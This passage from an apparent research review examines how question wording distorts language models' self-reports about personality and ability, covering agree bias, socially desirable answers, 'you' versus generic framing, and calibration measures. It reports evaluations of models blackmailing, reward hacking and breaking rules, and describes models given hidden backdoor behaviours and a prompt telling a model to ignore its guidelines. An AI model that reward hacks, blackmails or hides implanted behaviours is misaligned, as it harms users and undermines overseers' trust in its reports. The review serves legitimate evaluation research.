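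The same wording also had opposite effects on two models' accuracy. On the liability task, the yes/no question raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 50 to 80 percent but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 83 to 66 percent.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly inclined to "yes" and others strongly inclined to "no". It also describes how average accuracy can hide this. If "yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions, a model that always says "yes" is 50 percent accurate, which might be mistaken for weak ability. The benchmark instead calculates accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no", and takes the lower figure as its baseline, so a model that always says "yes" scores zero.

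A model can favour one answer for several reasons. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a "yes" combines a verdict on the question, a choice of word and, usually, a choice of the first option listed. It builds on a 2025 finding by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that models too often say "yes" to both or "no" to both when asked separately whether they approve of an action and whether they oppose it. Braun's example prompts always list "Yes" before "No", so they can't separate a preference for a word from a preference for a position.

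### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Many personality questionnaires include reversed statements, as the survey experiment on crime did. Agreeing with one of these reverse-keyed items lowers the respondent's score for the trait. For example, a questionnaire on extraversion might include both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted".

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, used such items to calculate what they call agree bias. Answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score for an ordinary statement stays as it is, and the score for a reverse-keyed statement is subtracted from 6, so that a high number always means more of the trait. Then:

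agree bias = average score on ordinary statements − average corrected score on reverse-keyed statements

A consistent respondent gets zero. One who strongly agrees with everything gets 5 − (6 − 5) = 4, the maximum.

The same calculation works for claims about ability. Suppose three models rate the statements "I can find the bug in this program" and "I cannot find the bug in this program". The scores here are invented.

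| Model | "I can" | "I cannot" | "I cannot", corrected | Agree bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

An evaluator who used only "I can" would rate A and B as equally confident, while one who used only "I cannot" would rate A and C as equally confident and B as doubtful. Using both statements shows that B tends to agree and C tends to disagree, and that neither has given usable information about whether it can find the bug. The two statements don't show whether A is right, because a model that scores 5 and 1 has an agree bias of zero even if it then fails to find the bug.

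Sühr and colleagues gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared their answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online. The average human agree bias was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, significantly outside the human range. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 percent of people, but this difference was not statistically significant.

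The correction for reverse-keyed items is easy to get wrong. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, corrects an earlier version that compared models' raw answers on these items with human answers that had already been reversed. Fixing the mistake moved GPT-5.4-mini from first place among 37 models to tenth among 36. The earlier version also tried to measure the tendency to agree by subtracting the average raw answer on reverse-keyed items from the average on ordinary ones. In the example above, model B, which tends to agree, would score 4 − 4 = 0, while model A, which has no lean, would score 4 − 2 = 2. This difference measures whether a respondent distinguishes between the two kinds of statement, so it is zero for someone who agrees with everything.

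### Separating bias from trait in 56 models

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It covers 56 models, 46 of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and ten proprietary, including models from the Claude and GPT-5.4 families. The first questionnaire had 300 items on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), with 40 to 60 percent of the items for each trait reverse-keyed. The models also completed questionnaires and choice tasks about risk. In the main version of the study, each item came in a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

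The analysis treats every answer as the sum of a few parts:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), θ is the respondent's trait, and k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is a pull towards one end of the scale, whatever the item is about, and ε is random noise. Reversing a statement changes the sign of the trait's contribution but not the bias, so the two can be separated.

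Suppose that, on a five-point scale, a model's real view of its bug-finding ability is 4 and its bias toward agreeing, b, is +1. Ignoring noise, it rates "I can" as 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and "I cannot" as 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. Adding half the difference between the two answers to the midpoint gives the model's real view (3 + (5 − 3)/2 = 4). Subtracting the midpoint from their average gives the bias ((5 + 3)/2 − 3 = 1). On this scale, agree bias as Sühr and colleagues define it is exactly twice b.

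The equation also implies that, across many respondents, scores on ordinary and reverse-keyed items should correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in their traits, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the 56 models. Five of the models had given the same number to every item, but excluding them did not make any of the correlations negative.

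If ρ is this correlation, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, ρ was +0.68 among the models and −0.82 among people, so bias accounts for 84 percent of the variation between models and 9 percent between people. Across all five traits, the shares were 81 to 90 percent for models and 9 to 16 percent for people.

These percentages describe variation between models, not the share of any particular answer that bias determines. The models' estimated traits all clustered near the middle of the scale, so the real differences between them were small, and even a moderate bias could account for most of the variation in their answers. Models differ much more in ability. If their answers about ability reflect those differences, bias would account for a smaller share of the variation than it does for personality.

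Some models were also biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement, and each model's bias was fairly stable within the same kind of questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues do not call this acquiescence, because acquiescence should push all respondents the same way. They do not identify the cause, but they doubt that it is a trained habit of pleasing users, since that should produce mostly agreement.

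More capable models were less biased. Among the open-weight models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. Across the instruments that contained both kinds of item, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average person. The proprietary models were still more than twice as biased as the average person, even though they were released much more recently than the models in the 2023 studies.

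Bias can also make a poor questionnaire look reliable. Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by whether a respondent's answers to different items are consistent. When nearly all the items were worded in the same direction, the models' answers were very consistent because the same bias affected every item. When half the items were reverse-keyed, consistency fell to about zero. Consistency tended to fall as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. Asking a model to rate twenty versions of "I can do this" could therefore produce consistent, convincing answers that reveal little about its ability.

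Reverse-keyed items often contain a negation such as "not", and models sometimes handle negation badly. To check whether this could explain their result, Meyer and colleagues used only reverse-keyed personality items without negations, and the correlations hardly changed. The problem could still affect answers to "I cannot find the bug", which differs from "I can find the bug" only by a negation. Rewording the reversed statement as "I would miss the bug" avoids the negation.

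### Answers that make the model look good

Socially desirable responding means choosing answers that make the respondent look good, such as agreeing with "I keep my cool" and disagreeing with "I worry about things". The respondent still treats opposite statements as opposites, so agree bias can be zero even though the answers are misleading. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, this effect counts as part of the trait.

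Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that models that are now old described themselves more favourably when a prompt contained more questionnaire items. They gave each model a 100-item Big Five personality questionnaire and varied how many items appeared in one prompt. As the number rose from one to 20, GPT-4 described itself as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and as less neurotic. Its scores shifted by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations (a common measure of how much people differ). Going from one item to ten shifted Llama 3's scores by 0.98 standard deviations, but Llama 2's by only 0.18.

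The answers probably shifted because the models recognised the test. After seeing five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items, even when the prompt contained only one question.

Reversing all the items cut GPT-4's shift from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54. A tendency to agree may therefore explain part of the shift, but more than 40 percent of it remained. Paraphrasing the items and changing their order made little difference. This suggests that a model might answer a question about its abilities differently when the question reads like part of an evaluation than when it comes up in ordinary conversation, though nobody has shown this.

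In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave models the same questionnaire with instructions either to answer honestly or to make a good impression, and used the difference to measure socially desirable responding. To reduce it, they built a version in which the model chooses between two statements that are about equally flattering and indicates how strongly it prefers one. They report that reducing the desirable answers could also make it harder to recover the intended profile, and that this trade-off varied between models. A similar question about ability might ask a model whether it is more likely to find a bug or to prove a theorem, since neither answer is simply a boast. The answer would rank the two tasks but would not establish that the model can do either one.

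In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether the problem comes from using questionnaires designed for people. Many items written for people, such as statements about enjoying parties, make little sense for a model. Contreras wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, including hedging, adding disclaimers and refusing harmless requests, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers were stable and grouped into five traits. On the items kept after analysis, the gaps between ordinary and reversed statements were small, at most 0.22.

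Contreras then compared the self-descriptions with behaviour. The models responded to 20 realistic prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged only 0.09 across the five traits. The highest was 0.40, for wordiness, and this estimate is uncertain because there were only 25 models. The trait closest to this report's subject is guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests. People's ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five, but their correlation with the self-descriptions was −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded.

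A questionnaire can be well suited to models, give stable results and largely avoid bias towards agreeing, yet still predict behaviour poorly. Contreras also asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios with four possible responses, and the resulting ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the ranking from the agree/disagree statements.

Contreras avoided self-deprecating items, such as those asking a model to admit doing something "unnecessarily", because models uniformly disagree with them. The same rule may apply to capability disclaimers. Models could all disagree with "I am bad at finding bugs", for example. "I cannot open web pages" might get a different response, since developers train models on many sentences of that kind.

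### What carries over to "can you?"

None of these studies asked models what they can do. Tjuatja and colleagues asked for opinions, Braun asked about legal texts, and the questionnaires covered personality, attitudes to risk or habits. Even Contreras's items on refusal concern what a model tends to do, which may differ from what it can do.

The results still justify some caution about a single "yes" or "no". Answer format changed models' responses to questions about opinions, facts and self-descriptions, and there is no obvious reason why questions about ability would be different. The direction of the change is much harder to predict. Models can lean toward either "yes" or "no", whereas research on people would suggest extra "yes" answers. The lean can also change with the language and the kind of question, so an evaluator can't correct for it by discounting every "yes" by a fixed amount.

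The size of the effect is just as uncertain. Wording will probably matter little for questions with obvious answers, such as whether a modern chatbot can write a short poem. It could matter more for tasks near the limit of a model's ability, where "yes" and "no" are both plausible. This is a guess based on a similar idea about people, that wording mainly sways those with weak opinions, and the evidence for that idea was poor.

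No published experiment appears to have asked models about the same tasks in yes/no, agree/disagree and reversed forms and then had them attempt the tasks. *Strangers to Themselves* includes a capability evaluation in its test of phrasing, but it changes who the question is about and keeps the yes/no form and the direction of the statement the same.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) comes close in another respect, because it compares models' predictions about themselves with what they then do. Models that accept both images and text answered a question using only one of the two, then predicted what they would answer if they also had the other. The researchers avoided yes/no questions, citing Tjuatja and colleagues, and had the models name the answer they expected to give.

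Wording still affected these predictions. The original prompt included a remark that repeating the current answer was to be expected if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this remark raised the median rate at which models predicted a change of answer on one dataset from 10.3 to 32.0 percent. However, across four alternative wordings and two models, answers changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons.

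## Questions about "you", about AI in general, and questions that suggest an answer

If a model has any information specific to its own abilities, its answer to "Can you find the bug in this program?" should predict whether it finds the bug better than its answer to the same question about today's AI models. *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) tests this idea in nine evaluations, one of them about ability.

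### The same question about two subjects

Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, who ran the study, first measured what the models did, using nine evaluations. Eight cover conduct, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, breaks an airline's rules for a pushy customer, or resorts to blackmail in a staged scenario. The ninth, called Capability, measures how accurately a model answers multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects from MMLU, a widely used test. Of the twelve model entries, six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning off and with reasoning at a low setting.

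Each evaluation has many conditions, each with a measured rate. In Capability, a condition is one subject, such as abstract algebra, and the rate is the share of 20 questions that the model answers correctly. The researchers asked the model to predict each condition's rate in a separate prompt. One version described the situation and asked in how many out of 100 such cases "you" would act in the stated way, which in Capability means answering correctly. The generic version asked the same about "capable AI agents in general". Other versions showed the model the exact test material and asked for a prediction on each item, and the researchers averaged these predictions for each condition.

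The researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the results, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model that gives the same number for every condition scores 0. The researchers chose their prompt settings on one part of the data and wrote down their main claims before scoring the rest. For Capability, the rest was 23 subjects.

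| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model, about itself, with the exact items | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, with the exact items | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Other models, about themselves, with the exact items (averaged) | +0.35 | +0.62 |
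| Other models' measured results (averaged) | +0.53 | +0.83 |

Seeing the exact items helped a great deal, but asking about "you" did not, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is well within the margin of error. The model also had no advantage over an outside model in predicting from its own track record. When the researchers showed a model its measured rates on other conditions, its predictions reached +0.19, while those of an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 with the same record.

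The generic question had a different subject from the direct one and also an extra introduction, so Blandfort and Pawar ran a cleaner comparison on the six smaller models. Changing only the subject of the final question, from "you" to AI agents, raised the correlation from +0.11 to +0.19. When they also rewrote the description so that "you" appeared nowhere before the question, the two versions scored almost the same, at +0.07 and +0.06. With the exact items, every version scored between +0.32 and +0.38. The advantage of the generic wording therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, but the word "you" did not reliably improve the predictions in any version.

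### What the capability result can show

On Capability, other models' answers about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's accuracy (+0.62) than the model's own answers did (+0.43). Part of this gap probably comes from averaging, since errors in many separate predictions tend to cancel out. Taking one model's answers at a time gives a fairer comparison. When models could see the exact questions, a model's answers correlated at +0.43 with its own accuracy and at +0.40 with the accuracy of other models.

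That near tie looks like strong evidence that models know nothing special about their own abilities, but on this evaluation there was hardly anything special to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's pattern of results is specific to it as follows:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. Twenty questions give only a rough measure of accuracy in a subject, so even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below 1. For Capability, the share is about 0.04, so r is about 98 percent of c, which means the models were less accurate in the same subjects.

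A model with perfect knowledge of itself could therefore score only slightly higher than one that knew only which subjects are difficult for AI models. The two questions would have produced similar scores whether or not the models had any self-knowledge.

When asked directly and working from a description, models scored only +0.06 on questions about themselves and +0.10 on questions about AI agents. Knowing which subjects are hard for AI would have been enough to score well, because the other models' results reached +0.83. The models either didn't know which subjects were hard or didn't use what they knew.

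The evaluations in which more of the variation is specific to the model have other problems. For breaking the airline's rules, the model-specific share of reliable variation was about 0.97, but that test had only seven conditions, and the models saw only the opening of what became a long conversation. The demographic bias test is probably the best single test, because about three-quarters of its reliable variation was specific to the model, the prompt contained all the relevant material, and there were 33 conditions. With the exact items, the questions about "you" and about AI agents both scored +0.26. This supports the main conclusion, but for behaviour rather than ability.

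Capability also differs from the other evaluations because the model has to predict its own answer and judge whether that answer is right, so a model that is confidently wrong will predict success. When the exact question is in the prompt, the model may in effect attempt it before making the prediction, and what seems to be a report about itself may just be the result of working through the question. In one follow-up, Blandfort and Pawar showed models the questions and asked how other models, identified by name, would do. The predictions matched the accuracy of the model making them (+0.28) better than that of the model named (+0.21).

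The correlation measures only how well the predictions identify which subjects a model does better in. It does not measure whether predicted accuracy is too high or too low overall, which the word "you" affected most clearly.

### The flattering shift

In six of the evaluations, a high rate means misbehaviour. When models were given a description of these evaluations, they predicted rates that were on average 15 percentage points lower if the question was about "you" than if it was about AI agents. When they were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. This resembles the socially desirable answers that models give to personality questionnaires.

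The models' replies suggest how the shift arises. When asked what "you would do", models often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and predicted exactly zero. When asked the generic question, they more often estimated how frequently such things happen. In the follow-up with the exact items, the answer about "you" was zero and the answer about AI agents was above zero in 27 percent of pairs. The reverse happened in 3 percent.

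A model that predicts it would never blackmail anyone is describing what it would choose to do, and it may still be quite able to write the threatening email. The 15 points therefore don't show that models overclaim ability.

On Capability, where a high rate is flattering, asking about "you" instead of AI agents raised the predictions by only 7 points from a description and 2 points with the exact questions. From a description, the prediction about "you" was closer to the models' measured accuracy, at 8 points below it, compared with 15 points below for AI agents. With the exact questions, both predictions were too high, by 7 points for "you" and 5 points for AI agents.

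The more flattering answer could be the more accurate one, even for misbehaviour. One evaluation tested a form of reward hacking by offering the model more points for an answer it believed to be wrong and measuring how often it gave that answer. Predictions shifted most on this evaluation, by 32 points, but those about "you" were only 2 points too low on average, while those about AI agents were 31 points too high. Blandfort and Pawar added their analysis of the shift after seeing the held-back results, so it is better treated as a description of these models than as a confirmed prediction about others.

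### Presuppositions and hints

A question can suggest its own answer by taking something for granted, and the surrounding prompt can hint at the expected answer. Several recent experiments show that such cues change what models report about themselves, though most of these reports were not about ability.

Šekrst measured claims about consciousness, which nobody can check. As described earlier, denials became more common when the prompt began by telling the model that it had no inner life. When told instead to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, the finished OLMo 2 assistant asserted that it was conscious in 19 of 25 runs, compared with 2 of 25 for the question alone. That instruction implies that the model would give a different answer without its guidelines. At an earlier stage of post-training, the same instruction produced assertions of consciousness in only 3 of 25 runs.

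But when the prompt said a researcher believed the model had experiences and asked whether the researcher was right, the model denied it in 22 of 25 runs and never agreed. A cue that overrides the model's instructions may therefore affect its answers more than someone else's opinion does, although a single small model is weak evidence for that.

Blandfort and Pawar found that making a question more explicit could also change the answer. When they explained how they measured reward hacking, describing it as picking the wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself fell from 75 percent to zero, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 44 to 8 percent. Adding an explanation improved predictions only in the capability evaluation, and only slightly. They also tried the reverse approach, using slang and a reassurance that models do this all the time. Llama 4 Maverick had denied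 in all 23 conditions that it would ever misuse a tool. With the new wording, it gave a nonzero rate in nine of them, and its answers tracked its behaviour moderately well (+0.47). The same prompt didn't work on the other models they tried.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* tests a hint in a more controlled way and compares predictions with a measured outcome. Models labelled a film's genres from either its plot summary or its poster, and predicted what they would answer with both. The hint is the remark, mentioned earlier, about repeating the current answer if the missing input would add nothing. The researchers tried four other wordings on Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

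| Wording | Median predicted rate of changed answers |
|---|---|
| Default, with the hint | 10.3% |
| Hint kept, order of the two "sufficient"/"insufficient" options reversed | 9.7% |
| Both outcomes described as equally expected | 17.6% |
| Hint removed and the questions reworded neutrally | 20.9% |
| Hint removed, nothing else changed | 32.0% |

The actual rate was 68.8 percent, far above the median prediction under every wording. Two other tasks presented the same mathematical problem, one as text and the other as a picture, and the median prediction for both was zero under all five wordings. Wording can apparently change a self-report a lot on one task and not at all on another.

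Asking for a self-report also affected the models' answers. In the main experiment, each open-weight model answered once with a plain prompt and once with a longer prompt that also requested the report. On problems about the maximum flow through a network, with both text and picture available, the longer prompt lowered the median model's accuracy by 18.4 points. Evaluators who ask a model about its ability in the same prompt as the task may therefore underestimate how well it would do on the task alone.

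In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether the description of a useless tool could change a model's reports about itself. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each tool call, the model had to rate its own distress from 1 (at ease) to 7. Some runs included a tool described as clearing internal caches and returning the model to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete.

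After using this tool, models lowered their distress ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. With a neutral tool that reported the system's status, the drop was between zero and 0.57 points. The soothing description produced the full effect even with a plainer return message. When the system prompt told models that such language was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress, Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the tool, while Opus stopped using it altogether.

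The neutral tool is an imperfect comparison because the models chose when to call each tool, and the soothing tool's description invited them to call it when they noticed strain. Unusually high distress ratings tend to fall afterwards anyway. But distress also rose less over whole sessions when the soothing tool was available, though only slightly less for Gemini. The timing of individual calls doesn't obviously explain that.

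Szeider points out that the description might have changed something inside the models, much as a placebo can change how much pain a patient feels. If so, the ratings could be accurate reports of a state that is easy to manipulate. Either way, they were not a reliable sign of progress on the task. Szeider also suggests running the same test on confidence, for example with a "confidence boost" tool that does nothing. That would be closer to a question about ability, since an evaluator could compare the model's stated confidence with its success rate before and after it uses the tool.

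### When self-reports carried information

Models' answers about themselves have some value. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of nine kinds of question whose answers can be checked against the model's behaviour. One asks whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer, and another asks how often a given feature would appear in its output. Only one of the nine directly concerns success, by asking the model how likely it is to answer correctly.

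Raw accuracy is misleading on such questions. If an edit changes a model's answer in 5 percent of cases, the model can be right 95 percent of the time by always predicting no change. The researchers therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that uses only the model's overall rates, not the particular example. The result, which they call skill, is zero for a model that does no better than the rule. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, showed a small but real skill of +0.147 out of a maximum of 1. In one example, a misleading addition to a school maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both had predicted that their answer would stay the same.

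The benchmark also provides the best evidence that wording sometimes matters little. Zeng and colleagues gave six models five of the tasks in four versions: the default, one without the required answer format, one with the question paraphrased, and one that changed what the model could see, for example by hiding the correct answer. The average raw score stayed between 0.789 and 0.809, and no version was consistently better.

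The test shows that ordinary rephrasing, without a hint or a loaded assumption, need not make self-reports much less accurate on average. Individual answers may still have changed, because the average stays the same if about as many become wrong as become right. A change of 0.02 is also not trivial when the best model's skill is 0.147, and on one task the paraphrase lowered the score by 0.06.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) provide stronger opposing evidence in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They studied versions of Qwen3-14B that had learned hidden behaviours through extra training. One switched to French whenever a rare marker appeared in the prompt, and another gave confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. For each version, they compared the model's internal activity on its special training data with its activity on ordinary prompts, and treated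 the difference as a representation of the hidden behaviour. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to keep that representation active while the model answered general questions about itself.

With the adapter, the models often described what they had learned. The researchers asked 100 general questions, took five answers to each, and counted a success if an automated judge found the behaviour in at least one of the five. Success averaged 66 percent across seven hidden behaviours and one control model, compared with 39 percent for an earlier method that uses one adapter for all models. For the French-speaking model, success stayed at 8 percent or less until training had established the behaviour, then rose above 50 percent. This suggests that the reports reflected what the model had learned rather than merely repeating its training data.

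These results show that a model can contain information about its own behaviour that an ordinary question does not bring out, but not that a better question would do so. The method needs access to the model's weights and training data, and 29 percent of all answers confidently described a behaviour that the researchers had not implanted. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite earlier work by Betley and colleagues in which trained models described their new behaviour without any adapter, but add that this works much less well when the behaviour appears only under a narrow condition.

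Without special training, models in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* also sometimes stated that their input was not enough to settle the question. These warnings were usually right on driving questions that provided only half of a car's camera views. For the median model and set of views, adding the other views changed the answer in every case with a warning, compared with 28.7 percent of all cases. Of the answers that changed, 58.6 percent had come with a warning. But there were only 55 questions, and on the film task a warning was barely more informative than chance.

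Blandfort and Pawar found another example while training models to predict their own behaviour. They measured how much more often a model claims a behaviour when claiming it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". This lean differs so much between models that general knowledge of AI assistants should be little help in predicting it. Yet before any training, two of the four models predicted their own lean on different topics with correlations of about 0.76. The correlation for a third was 0.46, and the fourth failed. The training prompts included sample questions, so the models may have relied on how they would answer those. Training raised the correlations to between 0.72 and 0.95, but it also changed the lean itself, and the improvement did not carry over broadly to the nine evaluations.

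In several of these cases, the prompt contained the material the model would have to respond to. Asking for a comparison helped less reliably. On Capability, with a description, asking which of two subjects the model was more likely to succeed in gave a correlation of +0.29, compared with +0.06 for a direct estimate. But with the exact questions, the comparison gave only +0.09, while the direct estimate gave +0.43.

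### Do models recite a general account of AI assistants?

Blandfort and Pawar propose that models learn from text about AI assistants how such assistants generally behave, and repeat this in the first person when asked about "you". Neither pretraining nor the usual post-training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies, so there is little reason for it to learn anything more specific.

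Models' self-reports were stable when the researchers repeated the questions, so random variation does not explain why the reports predicted so little of the models' behaviour. In the smaller models, the reports resembled each other more than they resembled the models' actual results. On Capability, working from a description, one model's predictions about itself correlated at +0.38 with another's but at only +0.12 with its own results. Larger models did not clearly do better, although the data could not rule out a modest improvement. Zeng and colleagues likewise found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. After both were trained on such questions, a Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did, though self-prediction had an advantage in another pair.

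Behavioural evidence supports the explanation's first claim well, that the answers are mostly generic. The second claim, that they come from text about AI assistants, is an inference, because nobody has traced these particular models' self-descriptions to their training data. In the small models that Šekrst traced, such phrases came mainly from post-training dialogues. If larger models are similar, much of the models' general picture of AI may come from examples that developers selected, and less from other writing about AI.

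Šekrst's results also suggest limits to the assistant picture. When the finished OLMo 2 assistant had to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 cases, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning. It seems to have drawn on whatever kind of text the request resembled. A question like "can you do this?" resembles a conversation with an assistant, so it would probably bring out the assistant's usual phrases.

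Shared training could also make self-knowledge look generic. If two models have the same strengths and weaknesses, accurate reports from both will match, and each will predict the other's results. On Capability, this explanation is hard to exclude because the models' patterns of results were nearly identical. It fits the direct questions less well, because answers based on real knowledge of shared strengths should have predicted the results, and these answers scored close to zero.

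A direct question about "you" probably produces mostly a general and not very accurate picture of AI assistants, skewed towards the flattering answer. A question that includes the task also draws on how the model interprets that task. Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapters show that more specific information can exist without affecting the usual answer. They attribute this to the same reliance on general answers, since models tend to fall back on standard claims about being helpful and harmless.

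If models' general picture of AI comes from training text, it should also be out of date, because a model can only train on text about existing systems, most of which will be weaker than the model itself. The underestimates on Capability would fit this, since models placed AI agents in general 15 points below their own measured accuracy. But the models overestimated themselves once they saw the exact questions, and no experiment has tested the idea directly. A good test would ask a new model about tasks that it can do and earlier models could not, then compare its answers about "you" with its answers about AI in general.

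## Asking for a probability of success

A yes-or-no answer poorly describes a model's ability on a task that it completes in some runs but not in others. Two equally able models could answer "Can you find the bug in this program?" differently because one requires a higher chance of success before it answers "yes". If the question is "How likely are you to find the bug?", the person asking can decide what chance is high enough.

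A single forecast is hard to check because a model that gives itself a 70 percent chance of success may fail even if the forecast was sound. An evaluator therefore needs forecasts and attempts for many tasks. A question that asks for a probability must also state the conditions of the attempt, just as a "can you?" question must.

In-advance confidence is the probability of success that a model states before it attempts a task. Most research instead uses the confidence a model states in an answer it has just given, which is closer to a grade on finished work than to a claim about capability.

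### Calibration error and AUROC

Forecasts can be too high or too low overall, and can fail to separate the tasks a model can do from those it can't. Suppose a model forecasts its chances of success on five programming tasks, then attempts each one once. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Forecast | Result | Forecast lowered by 30 | Forecast raised by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a settings file | 90% | Success | 60% | 100% |
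| Repair a date calculation | 80% | Failure | 50% | 90% |
| Write a unit test | 70% | Success | 40% | 80% |
| Fix a memory leak | 60% | Failure | 30% | 70% |
| Speed up a database query | 50% | Failure | 20% | 60% |

The average forecast is 70 percent and the model succeeds on 40 percent of the tasks, so it is overconfident by 30 points. Calibration error makes this comparison separately for high and low forecasts. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into groups, finds the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

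calibration error = sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |average forecast − success rate|

Researchers often sort forecasts into ten groups, but five tasks are only enough for two. The two highest forecasts average 85 percent, and one of the two tasks succeeds, a gap of 35 points. The other three average 60 percent, and one of the three tasks succeeds, a gap of 26.7 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the tasks gives a calibration error of (2/5 × 35) + (3/5 × 26.7) = 30 points.

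AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. The example has two successes and three failures, which makes six pairs. The settings file has a higher forecast than all three failures, and the unit test has a higher forecast than two, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random forecasts would score about 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

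Lowering every forecast by 30 points cuts the calibration error from 30 points to 4, and raising every forecast by 10 increases it to 40. AUROC stays at 0.83 in both cases because the order of the tasks doesn't change. A new wording could therefore make a model's forecasts much higher or lower without changing how well they rank tasks. An evaluator could correct for such a shift by measuring it on a sample of tasks and subtracting it from every forecast.

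Yes/no answers would hide how the forecasts had changed. If the model answers "yes" whenever its forecast is above 65 percent, it answers "yes" for three of the five tasks with the original forecasts, none with the lowered ones and four with the raised ones.

The correction stops working near the top of the scale. Raising every forecast by 20 points would put the first two tasks at the 100 percent limit, and the tie would reduce AUROC to 0.75. A model that already gives almost every task a high probability can't raise its forecasts much without losing information. Real changes in wording could also affect some tasks more than others.

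Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. A model that forecasts 40 percent for each of five tasks and completes two of them has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its forecasts don't help in choosing between the tasks. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for a simulated forecaster that always gave the average success rate.

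### Where the method comes from

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they had a model generate an answer, then asked it whether the answer was true. They took the probability that the model assigned to "True" as its confidence.

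They also wanted to estimate, before the model proposed an answer, the probability that it knew the answer, which is closer to in-advance confidence. They added a small output component and trained it on records of which questions the model had answered correctly, rather than asking the model for a probability in words. After training on trivia alone, the component partly predicted which arithmetic, programming and story-completion problems the model would get right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. The probability rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant source or a helpful hint.

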